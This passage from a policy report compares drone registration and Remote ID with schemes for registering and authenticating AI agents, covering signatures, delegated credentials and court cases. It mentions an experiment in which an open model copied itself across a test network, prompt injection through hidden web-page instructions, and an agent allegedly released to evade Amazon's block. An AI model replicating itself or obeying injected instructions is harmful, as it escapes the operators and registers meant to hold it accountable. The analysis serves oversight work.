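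This amounts to registration by operator, with a second number for the same person. An official who saw the code could look up whom an agent was acting for, but would not necessarily learn which product it was or what its owner had allowed it to do. Even if every resident signed up, the register would have fewer than half as many entries as China's drone register. Companies are left out, so the parcel company with its 50,000 sessions a day would have no entry. A person with one agent for her tax return and another for her shopping could register only one of them.

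Experts objected to the bill on security grounds in October. Pruul (2026) reports in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах*, an article in an Estonian business newspaper, that the ministry had allowed 12 days for consultation. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous in its current form. By the deadline, the State Chancellery, which supports the cabinet, had approved the draft, but no ministry had.

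Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration would not make an agent secure. He said that would require the agent to log in and sign about as securely as a person does with an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent with weaker protection than their own card, and an attacker could use the agent to gain access to their affairs. Ansper's point applies to every registered unit, because an entry proves that someone registered an agent but doesn't prove that the software now requesting a payment is that agent. China's activation lock for drones has the same weakness.

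The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act and considers it harder to establish who authorised an agent's action than to recognise that an agent is acting. Pruul's report on the approval gives a broader official purpose of ensuring that agents' actions are safe, under control and connected to a particular person. A code can help connect an action to a person, but safety and control would require more. A separate project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, covers part of that work by preparing ways for public services to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions.

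### A standard in Washington, an opinion in Beijing

US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify technical standards for authentication between AI agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. An airline could use such a standard to check an agent's credentials. The standard would not by itself produce a list of agents or operators, and someone would still have to decide whether the credentials should identify a person, a product or a session.

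The European Union already has a register of AI systems, though it did not design the register for agents. Under the AI Act, providers must enter themselves and certain high-risk systems in an EU database before putting those systems on the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that they must also register some systems they have judged not to be high-risk. The register probably misses most agents because they fall outside the listed uses. Each entry identifies a product and its provider, so French police could not learn from it which company had sent the messages asking for bank details.

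China's plan has attracted the most attention, partly because people have read more into it than it contains. The government published its Implementation Opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The document includes a commitment to explore a registration platform, but it does not require anyone to register. Officials can still decide later what unit to register, or drop the idea.

The document's Chinese title identifies it as *shíshī yìjiàn*, "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese authorities use to set out policy and direct other officials. It is not a law, an administrative regulation or a departmental rule. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only those kinds of instrument and their local counterparts can create penalties. An operator who ignored the Opinions could therefore be punished for breaking another law, but not for disobeying the Opinions.

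Some secondary sources nevertheless describe the Opinions as enforceable since 15 July 2026. This may be a confusion with another measure, because a policy document of this type does not gain penalties at a later date. Xinhua, the state news agency, called them "guidelines" in English, which describes their legal force better.

They still matter, because officials may run trials or write binding rules based on such a document, and companies that depend on official goodwill may act before they have to. But China's present drone register is not the right comparison, because the duty to register a drone rests on binding national legislation, the Interim Regulations of 2023. A compulsory register of agents would need a comparable legal basis. Its drafters would also have to add the operator, whom the official Chinese definition of an agent leaves out.

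### What could keep an unregistered agent from starting

A provider that runs agents on its own servers could copy China's activation lock, which keeps a new drone on the ground until its owner has registered. When the parcel company opened an account, the provider would look it up in the register and refuse to run its agents if it wasn't listed. Repeating the check at every session would require fewer than one query a second for this company.

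This lock would be stronger than the one on drones in one respect, because an agent on a provider's servers needs the provider for every step. If a regulator cancelled the parcel company's entry, the provider could stop all of the company's agents that day, including the helpers, as long as it had kept track of which account started them.

The lock would work better for some units than others. A check on the operator is simple because a provider already has an account for each customer, even if it hasn't verified the customer's legal identity. A check on the deployment would require the provider to know what job each agent was doing and to notice when that job changed. The provider could automatically issue each instance an identifier and keep the record itself, without a public entry. The most practical combination is probably a register of operators, further entries for deployments that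 can do serious harm, and instance logs that investigators can request. The parcel company would then have between one and thirteen entries, and the police could still trace a particular message to the session that sent it.

Operators could still evade the register. They could sign up under a borrowed identity, as a drone owner can, buy access from a reseller whose name is on the account, or use a foreign provider that doesn't check the register. Using a foreign provider would be easier than buying a drone abroad, because the customer needs only an internet connection and doesn't have to get a physical object across a border.

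Where no provider can apply the lock, the parties an agent deals with might be able to restrict it instead. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent could still run, which an activation lock would prevent, but it could not buy, sell or obtain data from those organisations. Chan and colleagues would only slow down agents without IDs. They also suggest rewarding agents that show an ID by letting them skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

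The disagreement is partly about how much exclusion is tolerable. If services refused all unregistered agents, operators would have a strong reason to register, but a hobbyist whose harmless agent looks up train times would be shut out. A looser rule that only slowed service to unregistered agents would let the hobbyist in, but a fraudster could still get through. Strictness is sensible where an agent can move money or sign a contract. Even there, a service can refuse an unregistered agent only if it can tell that it is dealing with an agent.

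Open-weight models leave the largest gap in registration. If an operator rents computers to run one, the company that owns the computers could ask who he is, although it may not know that he is running an agent. If he runs the model on his own machine, nobody else has to start it, so nobody else could refuse. The nearest equivalent in drone law is the home-built drone.

An agent might also start copies of itself that no person has chosen to run. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a test network in four trials out of five. The researchers had made the computers trivial to break into, so the result shows what such a model can do once it gets in, but not how often it would get into a well-defended network. Copies like these would have no entries in the register and,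 unless someone could trace them to the original, no known operator. Blycha and colleagues concede that their register would not stop such an agent from taking over a device. It could only make it harder for the agent to buy computing power or sell its work, and only when the agent deals with organisations that check the register.

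## How a drone identifies itself in flight, and who can read it

To look a drone up in a register, police need its number, which American owners have to mark on the outside. The FAA (2021) acknowledged in its final rule on Remote ID that people can read this marking only from close up, so it is little help while the drone is flying. Remote ID instead sends a number by radio, along with the drone's position. The position is as important as the number, because if five drones are flying over a park, a bystander with only a list of five numbers can't tell which one belongs to the drone above her.

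### What the message contains

Under the American rule, an owner can fly a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a separate transmitter to an older or home-built drone, or fly without a signal in an area the FAA has approved for a flying club, school or university. Built-in equipment and separate transmitters send slightly different messages.

| Field | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on transmitter |
|---|---|---|
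| Identity | The drone's serial number or a temporary "session ID" | The transmitter's serial number |
| Drone | Latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity | The same |
| Pilot | Current position and altitude of the controller | Position and altitude of the take-off point |
| Time | Time of the reading | The same |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

The third row matters to anyone looking for the pilot. If he launches from a lay-by with an add-on transmitter and then walks into the woods, the transmitter will keep broadcasting the lay-by's position, though he can't legally go far because he has to keep the drone in sight. He can also move the transmitter from one drone to another, so its serial number can be traced to him but not to a particular aircraft.

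A drone must send at least one message a second, and the horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet (about 30 metres), according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. That is accurate enough to direct a police officer to the right car park, but perhaps not to a specific car.

### From a phone screen to a name

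A man is flying a camera drone from a supermarket car park in Indianapolis. A woman two streets away sees it above her garden and opens a Remote ID app on her phone, which picks up the drone's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal directly. The app shows the drone's position, height, speed and serial number, as well as the position of the controller in the man's hands, but not his name. She could walk over and talk to him, which might settle the matter. An angry neighbour could also use the app to find him, which is a good reason for a pilot to dislike broadcasting his position.

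A police officer with the same app sees no more than she does. The FAA's registration database links the serial number to the man's name, but the public can't search it. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how police had to request the information. An officer sent the number to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on cases such as drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours. Flights in the ASSURE study typically lasted less than 35 minutes, so the man in the car park would have left long before the officer got a reply.

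All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about going through an FAA agent said it would significantly delay their response. Many of the tribal, state and local forces knew little about Remote ID. One said that it could help with public safety but that nobody there knew how to use it. GAO did not interview a representative sample, so these answers can't show how common the problem was across the country's police forces.

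Access has improved since. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users retrieve registration data, and the Department of Homeland Security had an agreement to use it. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, opted out. In March 2026 FAA staff showed police at a conference in Virginia how to see the registration data of nearby drones in an app. But GAO still lists Homeland Security's own app as unfinished, although the department had expected to complete the work by August 2025. An officer in Indianapolis might now get a name during the flight, if his force has access.

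A police officer may not need the registered owner's name. Stanley (2026), in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that police and security officials say they can resolve virtually all illegal drone flights by finding the pilot and talking to them. The controller's position is more useful for this than a name because an officer can act on it immediately and it leads to the person flying the drone, who may not be the registered owner.

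### Broadcasting to neighbours or reporting to a centre

The woman's phone received a broadcast from the drone, which anyone within range can pick up. A drone can also report over the internet to a central system, usually through a mobile network. A broadcast works without internet access, but it is lost unless someone nearby has a receiver switched on. An internet report can reach an office 1,000 kilometres away, and whoever runs the system can store it.

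In December 2019 the FAA proposed to require most drones to identify themselves both by radio broadcast and over the internet. Private companies would have collected the internet reports and passed them on as appropriate. The agency received about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists, and dropped the internet requirement from the final rule. It admitted that it had not foreseen many of the technical difficulties. The FAA's estimate of the net cost over ten years fell from about $582 million to $227 million, partly because the final rule let owners fit add-on transmitters to drones they already had.

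Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, objected to the change on privacy grounds. Its *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* argues that someone who tracks an airliner between two airports learns almost nothing about the people on board. A delivery drone flies from a shop to a house, so an observer could work out who receives packages, where from and when. Wing wanted the FAA to let operators use a network instead. A person could then look up a drone as it passed over without seeing its whole route, and police with proper credentials could get the rest.

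Jay Stanley of the ACLU came to the opposite conclusion, also on privacy grounds. He pointed out that the network plan would have let a few private companies, but not the public, see every drone in the country. He accepted that Remote ID has a downside for pilots, since an activist who films the police with a drone can no longer do so anonymously. But he thought people on the ground had the stronger claim, because drones are so useful for mass surveillance, and that a local broadcast was enough to let them know what was overhead.

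Wing was mainly defending its customers, while Stanley was mainly defending the people under the flight path. Wing's worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to a persistent observer, who would have to wait near the shop or put receivers around the neighbourhood. The network would protect customers from that observer by giving a complete record to someone else. Wing also had a commercial reason to want the network, because it hoped to use the same data to build a traffic management system for large drone fleets.

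The session ID in the table is meant as a compromise. It would be a temporary number, so a stranger couldn't link one flight to the next but the authorities could. The 2021 rule provides for it, but the FAA left the details for later, and in March 2026 Stanley still described it as something the agency had promised for years. He opposes it for police and corporate drones, because the woman in Indianapolis couldn't find out whether the drone over her garden on Tuesday was the one she had seen on Monday. Some police officers would welcome that. One told a conference in 2025 that Remote ID was "a huge problem for law enforcement", because criminals could learn to recognise the numbers of police drones.

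China requires both channels at once. Its standard for in-flight identification, GB 46750-2025, took effect on 1 May 2026 along with the activation standard. In China's paper to ICAO, the aviation authority justifies requiring both by the amount and variety of low-altitude traffic. Civil drones flew more than 45.3 million hours in China in 2025, an average of about 5,200 in the air at any moment. China also has the mobile coverage to make network reporting practical.

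The Chinese broadcast goes out over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth 5 or later without extra encryption, so ordinary phones can receive it. Its format differs from the one used in America and Europe, so an app written for American drones would presumably need changes to read it. The standard lets the drone, the controller or a cloud platform send the message over the network channel. The aviation authority has since been stricter. Lexis China's *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification* (2026) reports that drones must send the data directly to the authority's own management platform throughout the flight, and that manufacturers may not include a way to switch this off.

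The same authority keeps the register of owners, so it can link a flight to its owner's name without anyone being near the drone. The FAA also has owners' names, but under its rule it has no log of flights.

New Chinese drones must comply from the start. Owners of many drones already in use can meet part of the requirement for now with an add-on transmitter weighing less than 35 grams, or up to a seventh of the weight of a 250-gram drone. Every drone the standard covers must comply in full from 1 May 2029. Receivers are 13.5 centimetres square and 10 centimetres deep, small enough to install across a city, and can pick up a drone more than three kilometres away in good conditions.

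The United States may yet return to network reporting. Commercial operators told GAO that a broadcast couldn't supply the real-time data they needed to manage traffic, and in 2024 GAO recommended that the FAA find a way to provide it. The FAA replied in May 2026 that its coming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would do so. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was due on 7 December 2026 and was still under federal review four days before.

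### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot, and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule. Brennan accepted that the technology was appropriate for real safety problems. He objected that a drone would have to reveal its own position and its pilot's on every outdoor flight, which would let the government track people cheaply and without a warrant. He argued that this was an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

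The court rejected Brennan's claim in July 2022. In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, Judge Pillard (2022) wrote that it was "hard to see what could be private about flying a drone" outdoors. A pilot who flies a drone in plain view can't normally expect its location to stay secret.

But tracking a person in public can still count as a search if it goes on long enough. The US Supreme Court had earlier ruled against police who obtained days of a suspect's phone location records, and against police who attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. Pillard distinguished Remote ID from these cases on several grounds. The rule required owners to install a transmitter but did not have police monitor it. Recreational pilots flew only about seven times a month, for about 94 minutes in total, so their flights revealed little about the rest of their lives. Brennan himself estimated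 that the signal carried about a mile, and the FAA had no plans to store it. The message also contained no name, and only the FAA could match its serial number to one.

Brennan had attacked the rule as a whole, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application. The court did not decide how it would rule if a pilot challenged a particular use of it, such as police tracking him continuously or using the signal to locate him inside his home. It also acknowledged that collecting drone data might one day violate a pilot's rights.

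When the court decided the case, the FAA could give police an owner's details from the register only if they were relevant to the FAA's own enforcement work. In September 2023 the FAA widened its policy, and it can now share those details with any government agency investigating a possible violation of a law that agency enforces. Pillard had noted that such a change would require public notice, which the FAA gave, so the change does not breach the ruling. But a pilot who sued today could argue that police can obtain his name more easily than the court had assumed.

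Collecting the signals centrally has also become easier. In a trial for the FAA, ANRA Technologies (2023) gathered broadcast messages and converted them into network reports. sUAS News' *Pierce Aerospace Granted Follow on Award for FAA Remote ID Research* (2025) reports that one company had detected 100 million Remote ID transmissions since it began working with the universities on drone traffic. At one message a second, that would be about 28,000 hours of flying. The project was research and is not evidence that the government is following pilots. But a company with enough receivers could rebuild much of the national picture that the FAA gave up in 2021, even though each broadcast reaches only nearby receivers.

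### How many drones transmit, and how well

In the best available American figures, from ASSURE, 50.03% of registrations for commercial and other non-recreational flying listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025, as did 30.51% of recreational registrations. These shares are low, given that the FAA had been free to enforce the rule for a year. The agency had already given owners six extra months, until March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters were hard to find.

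These percentages are shares of entries in a register. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) misreports them as the share of drones that were actually broadcasting. Some of the registered drones may be in storage, and others may fly only at approved club fields, where they need no signal. Some of the listed transmitters may also be broken. The study's sensors couldn't measure the share of drones that were broadcasting, because a Remote ID receiver doesn't detect a drone that isn't transmitting. To find that share, researchers would have to count the silent drones by some other means, such as radar.

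Early equipment also varied in how well it complied. SkySafe, a drone detection company, tested products from seven manufacturers (ASDNews, 2024). DJI had "minor issues" and Autel "major flaws", while SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec failed to comply at all. The testers could find no signal from one EXO drone sold as having built-in Remote ID. SkySafe ran the tests just before enforcement began, so they are better evidence of how slowly manufacturers prepared than of how well drones on sale now comply.

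Estimates of broadcast range vary. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the sensors for the ASSURE study, put it at about three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and seven (13 kilometres) in the countryside. McNabb reports that in the data the sensors collected, reception was reliable within one mile and rare beyond ten. Add-on transmitters can perform worse. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* tested several commercial models in flight and found that signals dropped out well short of the distances their makers advertised. All of them met the industry standard, so improving their range would require a stricter standard rather than stricter enforcement of the existing one.

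A range of a mile is enough for a woman who wants to know about the drone over her garden, but an airport may need to watch several miles of approach path, which would require a chain of receivers. ASSURE found no consolidated network of such receivers in the United States, and its own researchers couldn't get permission to place sensors at the large hub airports they most wanted to study. Their sensors elsewhere provided useful evidence, including the flight path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. ASSURE's follow-up project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, still reported problems with data quality at the end of 2025, but described Remote ID as valuable for overseeing drone traffic.

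### Signals that are false or missing

A receiver displays whatever a message contains, even if it is false. *TBRD* (2025) points out that the American rule doesn't require any way to authenticate messages, that is, to check that they came from the drone they name. Someone could therefore transmit a false identity or position, or report a drone that doesn't exist. Many small drones lack sensors that can reliably detect other aircraft, and some may come to rely on Remote ID to keep their distance. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that false signals could then bring aircraft too close together.

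The industry standard has room in its messages for authentication data, and *TBRD* proposes a way to use it. The drone adds to each message a code computed with a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. A receiver that has kept the message can then check the code. A forger can learn the key then too, but too late to fake a message convincingly. The delay is a drawback, though a short one would hardly matter to an investigator.

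Authentication would show who sent a message but not whether the position in it was right, since a genuine drone could have a faulty or altered position reading. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) checks the claimed position against the strength of the received signal. If a drone claims to be 200 metres away, its signal should not be as weak as one sent from five kilometres away. The network channel has an advantage in verifying identity, because a central system could make each drone log in before accepting its reports. The system would still have to rely on the position the drone reported, unless it had receivers nearby to check it.

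Researchers have shown that people could falsify these signals, but that doesn't show that many do. A pilot with something to hide could more simply fly a drone that sends no signal. Remote ID can still be of some use in that case. Justice Department officials told GAO that it might help the FBI separate registered drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. If 20 drones were flying at a stadium and 19 were transmitting, security staff would know which one to worry about, provided they had another way to detect the twentieth.

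## How an AI agent could identify itself online

Anyone who sees a drone overhead knows it is a drone, so Remote ID only has to identify which one. An online shop that receives a request for a web page doesn't initially know whether it came from a person, that person's AI agent or an attacker imitating either.

Suppose the traveller from Leeds asks her agent to spend up to £80 on a suitcase for Lisbon. The agent could make three claims when it reaches a shop's website, and each needs a different kind of proof.

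| Claim | Proof | What the shop still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI agent" | Usually none, because few visitors would pretend to be one | Which agent it is |
| "I am this agent" | A signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce | Whether anybody authorised the purchase |
| "I act for this person, within these limits" | A credential signed by someone who has checked the person's consent | Whether the agent has understood what she wants |

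An agent can say that it is an agent in its User-Agent string, a line of text in which browsers and other programs name themselves. An online shop can normally believe a visitor that says this, but it can't conclude that its other visitors are people, because an agent may leave the statement out.

If online shops admit a well-known agent, a fraudster may want to impersonate it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why existing methods don't prevent this. Anyone can copy a User-Agent string, the text a program sends to identify itself to a website. A provider can publish a list of the internet addresses its agents use, but if it rents computers from a cloud company, the addresses belong to that company and earlier customers may have used them. Agreeing on a password with every website would be impractical for a provider with more than a few partners.

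The third claim is separate from the other two. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software sent a request helps a service very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission.

### Signing the request

To prove which agent is visiting a website, the agent's provider creates two long, mathematically related numbers, called a private key and a public key. The agent signs its requests with the private key, which the provider keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. RFC 9421, a standard that the IETF published in February 2024, describes how to attach a signature to a web request. A draft from the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, written by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major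 of Google, adapts the standard for agents and other automated visitors.

The provider publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. When the agent asks the shop for a page of suitcases, it adds three items to the request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address of the provider's keys. The shop fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the keys for later requests, or leave both steps to a company that filters its traffic.

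If the signature is valid, the shop knows that somebody with the provider's private key signed the request. The American Remote ID rule requires no such check. But Meunier and Major note that the shop can't tell from the signature who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Since the provider owns the key, the signature normally identifies a product or service rather than the running copy that is shopping for the suitcase. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and a dishonest provider could abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another.

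A purchase also needs a fuller signature than a page view. The signature must cover at least the shop's domain name and the address of the provider's keys. If it covers only those, somebody who obtained a copy of the request could attach the same signature to a different request to that shop until the signature expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The agent can restrict this reuse by also signing the exact page address and the type of request. But the signature still doesn't cover the body of the request, where a web form usually puts the item, the price and the delivery address. To protect those details, the agent has to compute a short code from the body and sign that too. The draft makes this step optional because most automated visitors only read pages.

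### Proving permission to buy

Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of their protocol. Many agents log in as the user, a practice that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, wants to end. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a review of AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, summarises the foundation's alternative as "on-behalf-of" delegation. Under this approach, the agent proves who it is and what it may do, and stays distinguishable from the user.

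South, Marro and colleagues (2025) developed a version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons, so the method could run on existing web systems. In such a system, the traveller might log in to her bank and approve the purchase, and the bank would issue a signed credential.

| Field | Entry for the suitcase |
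|---|---|
| Person | A customer number that the bank can trace to her |
| Agent | A public key made for this agent alone |
| Permission | Buy one suitcase |
| Spending limit | £80, including delivery |
| End | Friday at midnight |
| Issuer | The bank, with its signature |

The agent sends the credential to the shop with its signed order. The shop first checks the bank's signature, to make sure that nobody has forged the credential or raised the limit. It then checks that the order was signed with the key named in the credential. Without this check, a thief who copied the credential could use it with another agent. The agent also needs its own key, because if the provider used one key for all its customers, any of their agents could pass the check. Finally, the shop compares the order with the limits. It can accept a £75 suitcase on Thursday, but must refuse one for £85, or the same £75 suitcase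 on Saturday.

The shop can enforce the spending limit only on its own sales. If the credential were valid everywhere, the agent could spend £75 at each of three shops, and each order would be within the limit. The bank would have to keep the running total. Someone also has to turn the traveller's request into precise fields. South and colleagues propose translating ordinary language into access rules, but if the software misread "under eighty" as £80 per suitcase, the credential would be valid but authorize the wrong purchase.

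Her agent might also pass the payment to a second agent. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft on agents that work across organisations, sets out the principle that each handover should only narrow the permission. The payment agent could receive authority to spend £80 or less, but never £100. With most existing credentials, the shop can't verify this from the credential itself and has to trust that the issuer enforced it. That is a lot to ask when the agents belong to different companies and the shop has no agreement with either.

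An attacker who took over the agent by hiding instructions in a web page could still place an order with a genuine signature and credential. The traveller would then depend on the £80 limit to contain the loss.

### Cancelling the permission

On Wednesday a friend lends the traveller a suitcase, and she no longer wants the agent to buy one. She could tell the bank to revoke the credential, but the shop would find out only if it asked the bank before accepting the order. That check would add a little delay and reveal to the bank where she was shopping. Alternatively, the bank could issue credentials that the agent must renew every ten minutes. Once she cancelled, the bank could refuse the next renewal, and the agent would have at most ten minutes left to buy a suitcase.

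Withdrawing the provider's signing key would be a much blunter measure, because it would affect every customer whose agent used that key. It would also be slow. Meunier and Major state that their protocol has no revocation mechanism. A provider can remove a stolen key from its website but can't alert shops, which will keep accepting signatures made with that key until they refresh their copies. In the draft's sample settings, this takes up to a day.

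Some designers don't want anyone to be able to revoke an agent's identity. Drake's proposed registry has a rule called "No Administrative Identity Kill Switch", under which nobody may erase or cancel an agent's permanent identifier, although its credentials and permissions can still change. One argument for this is that investigators may need the identifier to trace what an agent did in the past. But a regulator couldn't stop an agent by cancelling its entry, as China can keep a drone from being activated by cancelling its registration. The regulator would have to go to whoever issued the agent's permissions, ran it or did business with it.

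### Standards and principles in 2026

There is more agreement that AI agents should be identifiable than on how to identify them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing their risks. Agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers, along with credentials that specify what they may do, expire after a set time and can't be passed on by the agent. Bengio and colleagues say this would let a shop check whom it is dealing with, an investigator attribute an act afterwards, and somebody intervene when an agent malfunctions. A signed request helps the shop, but attributing an act to a person also requires a record connecting the agent to its operator. The principle has no legal force, and the companion report describes its own findings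 as exploratory.

On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator released a set of technical standards called Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Its seven parts cover topics including the overall architecture, identity codes and the tools agents use. According to Bengio and colleagues, the identity projects in the series attempt to unify identifiers for agent packages and instances, as well as registration, credentials and authentication. A Chinese identity code could therefore distinguish the software from a running copy of it, which a provider-wide signing key can't do.

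It is less clear whether the code will lead to a person. The registration platform proposed in China's May policy would let people look up an agent's developer, deployment method, communication protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Bengio and colleagues' summary of this list doesn't include the operator. State television also presented the standards as a way for companies to plug in standard components and bring products to market sooner, which gives companies a reason to adopt the codes even if no official checks them.

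The IETF has finished RFC 9421 but not the work that applies it to agents. The current Web Bot Auth draft dates from 1 September 2026 and will expire in March 2027 unless the group updates it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its outgoing web requests under RFC 9421, and Cloudflare uses parts of the standard to verify signed agents. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a provider publish its agent's purpose and expected request rate.

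Work on delegation is more scattered. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), a participant in the group responsible for OAuth used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for drafts on agents and delegation, and found an "overwhelming amount": 32 from the previous six months. Shops can't check credentials from dozens of incompatible systems, so choosing which drafts the group adopts may matter more than inventing another method.

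The problem of what to identify came up again in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Flanagan, who attended, reports that a joint session of two working groups discussed how loosely OAuth had treated the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it. Another session dealt with tracing an agent's actions back through everyone who had delegated them. Kühlewind had requested a session on this in May (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), but the IETF turned the request down in July. One proposal, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would let an auditor reconstruct the chain from what the user wanted to what the agent did. For the suitcase, that would include the traveller's instruction, the bank's approval, the handover to the payment agent and the order.

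Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

### Agents that don't say what they are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only seven had published stable User-Agent strings and internet addresses that a website could use to verify them. An agent might disclose more than its documentation suggests, and some providers may have changed their practice since the survey. Still, most of these companies had not publicly committed to even the simplest of the three claims.

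Amazon has been litigating one such case for over a year. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its users while logged in to their accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon said in its complaint that it required all agents to act transparently in its store and had told Perplexity not to use Comet there. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and alleges that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded it. Amazon sued that November. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf.

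A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. It held that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the decision depended on how the agent works. The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that, under the anti-hacking laws, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

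Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners were best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, so the case is still undecided. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

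The August ruling doesn't give agents a right to shop without identifying themselves. The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws, and they left open a claim that an agent had broken a website's terms of use. They also said that the result might be different for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose provider contacted the website directly. This gives providers a reason not to contact websites from their own servers, where requests are easiest to sign, because doing so leaves them more exposed to a claim under the anti-hacking laws.

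Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, the same weekend it prepared the new complaint. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise the agent without a label.

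Amazon objected to more than the missing label, since it had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Shops could more easily turn away an agent that identified itself honestly, and they may have commercial reasons to do so. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Flanagan observes that an agent may complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement. A drone owner who switches on Remote ID gives up some privacy but can still fly, whereas an operator who labels an agent may lose access to the shop. Operators therefore have less reason to volunteer a label unless shops offer something in return.

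### What a label could reveal about a person

A drone's label reveals a flight. An agent's label could reveal what a person reads, writes and buys. The privacy objection to labelling agents rests on four premises:

1. People use agents for private matters.
2. An agent's label would stay the same from one service to the next.
3. Somebody could collect the records and connect them to a person.
4. The records would expose things that people can now keep to themselves.

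People almost certainly use agents for private matters. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, want a new contract without alerting their current clients, or are managing an illness. An agent's instructions can also reveal far more than a list of websites. A record of visits to airline websites shows an interest in flying, but the instructions behind those visits might show that the traveller has a medical condition, has a limited budget and is going to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. The court that upheld Remote ID relied partly on how little time hobbyists spend flying, whereas an agent could be at work all day.

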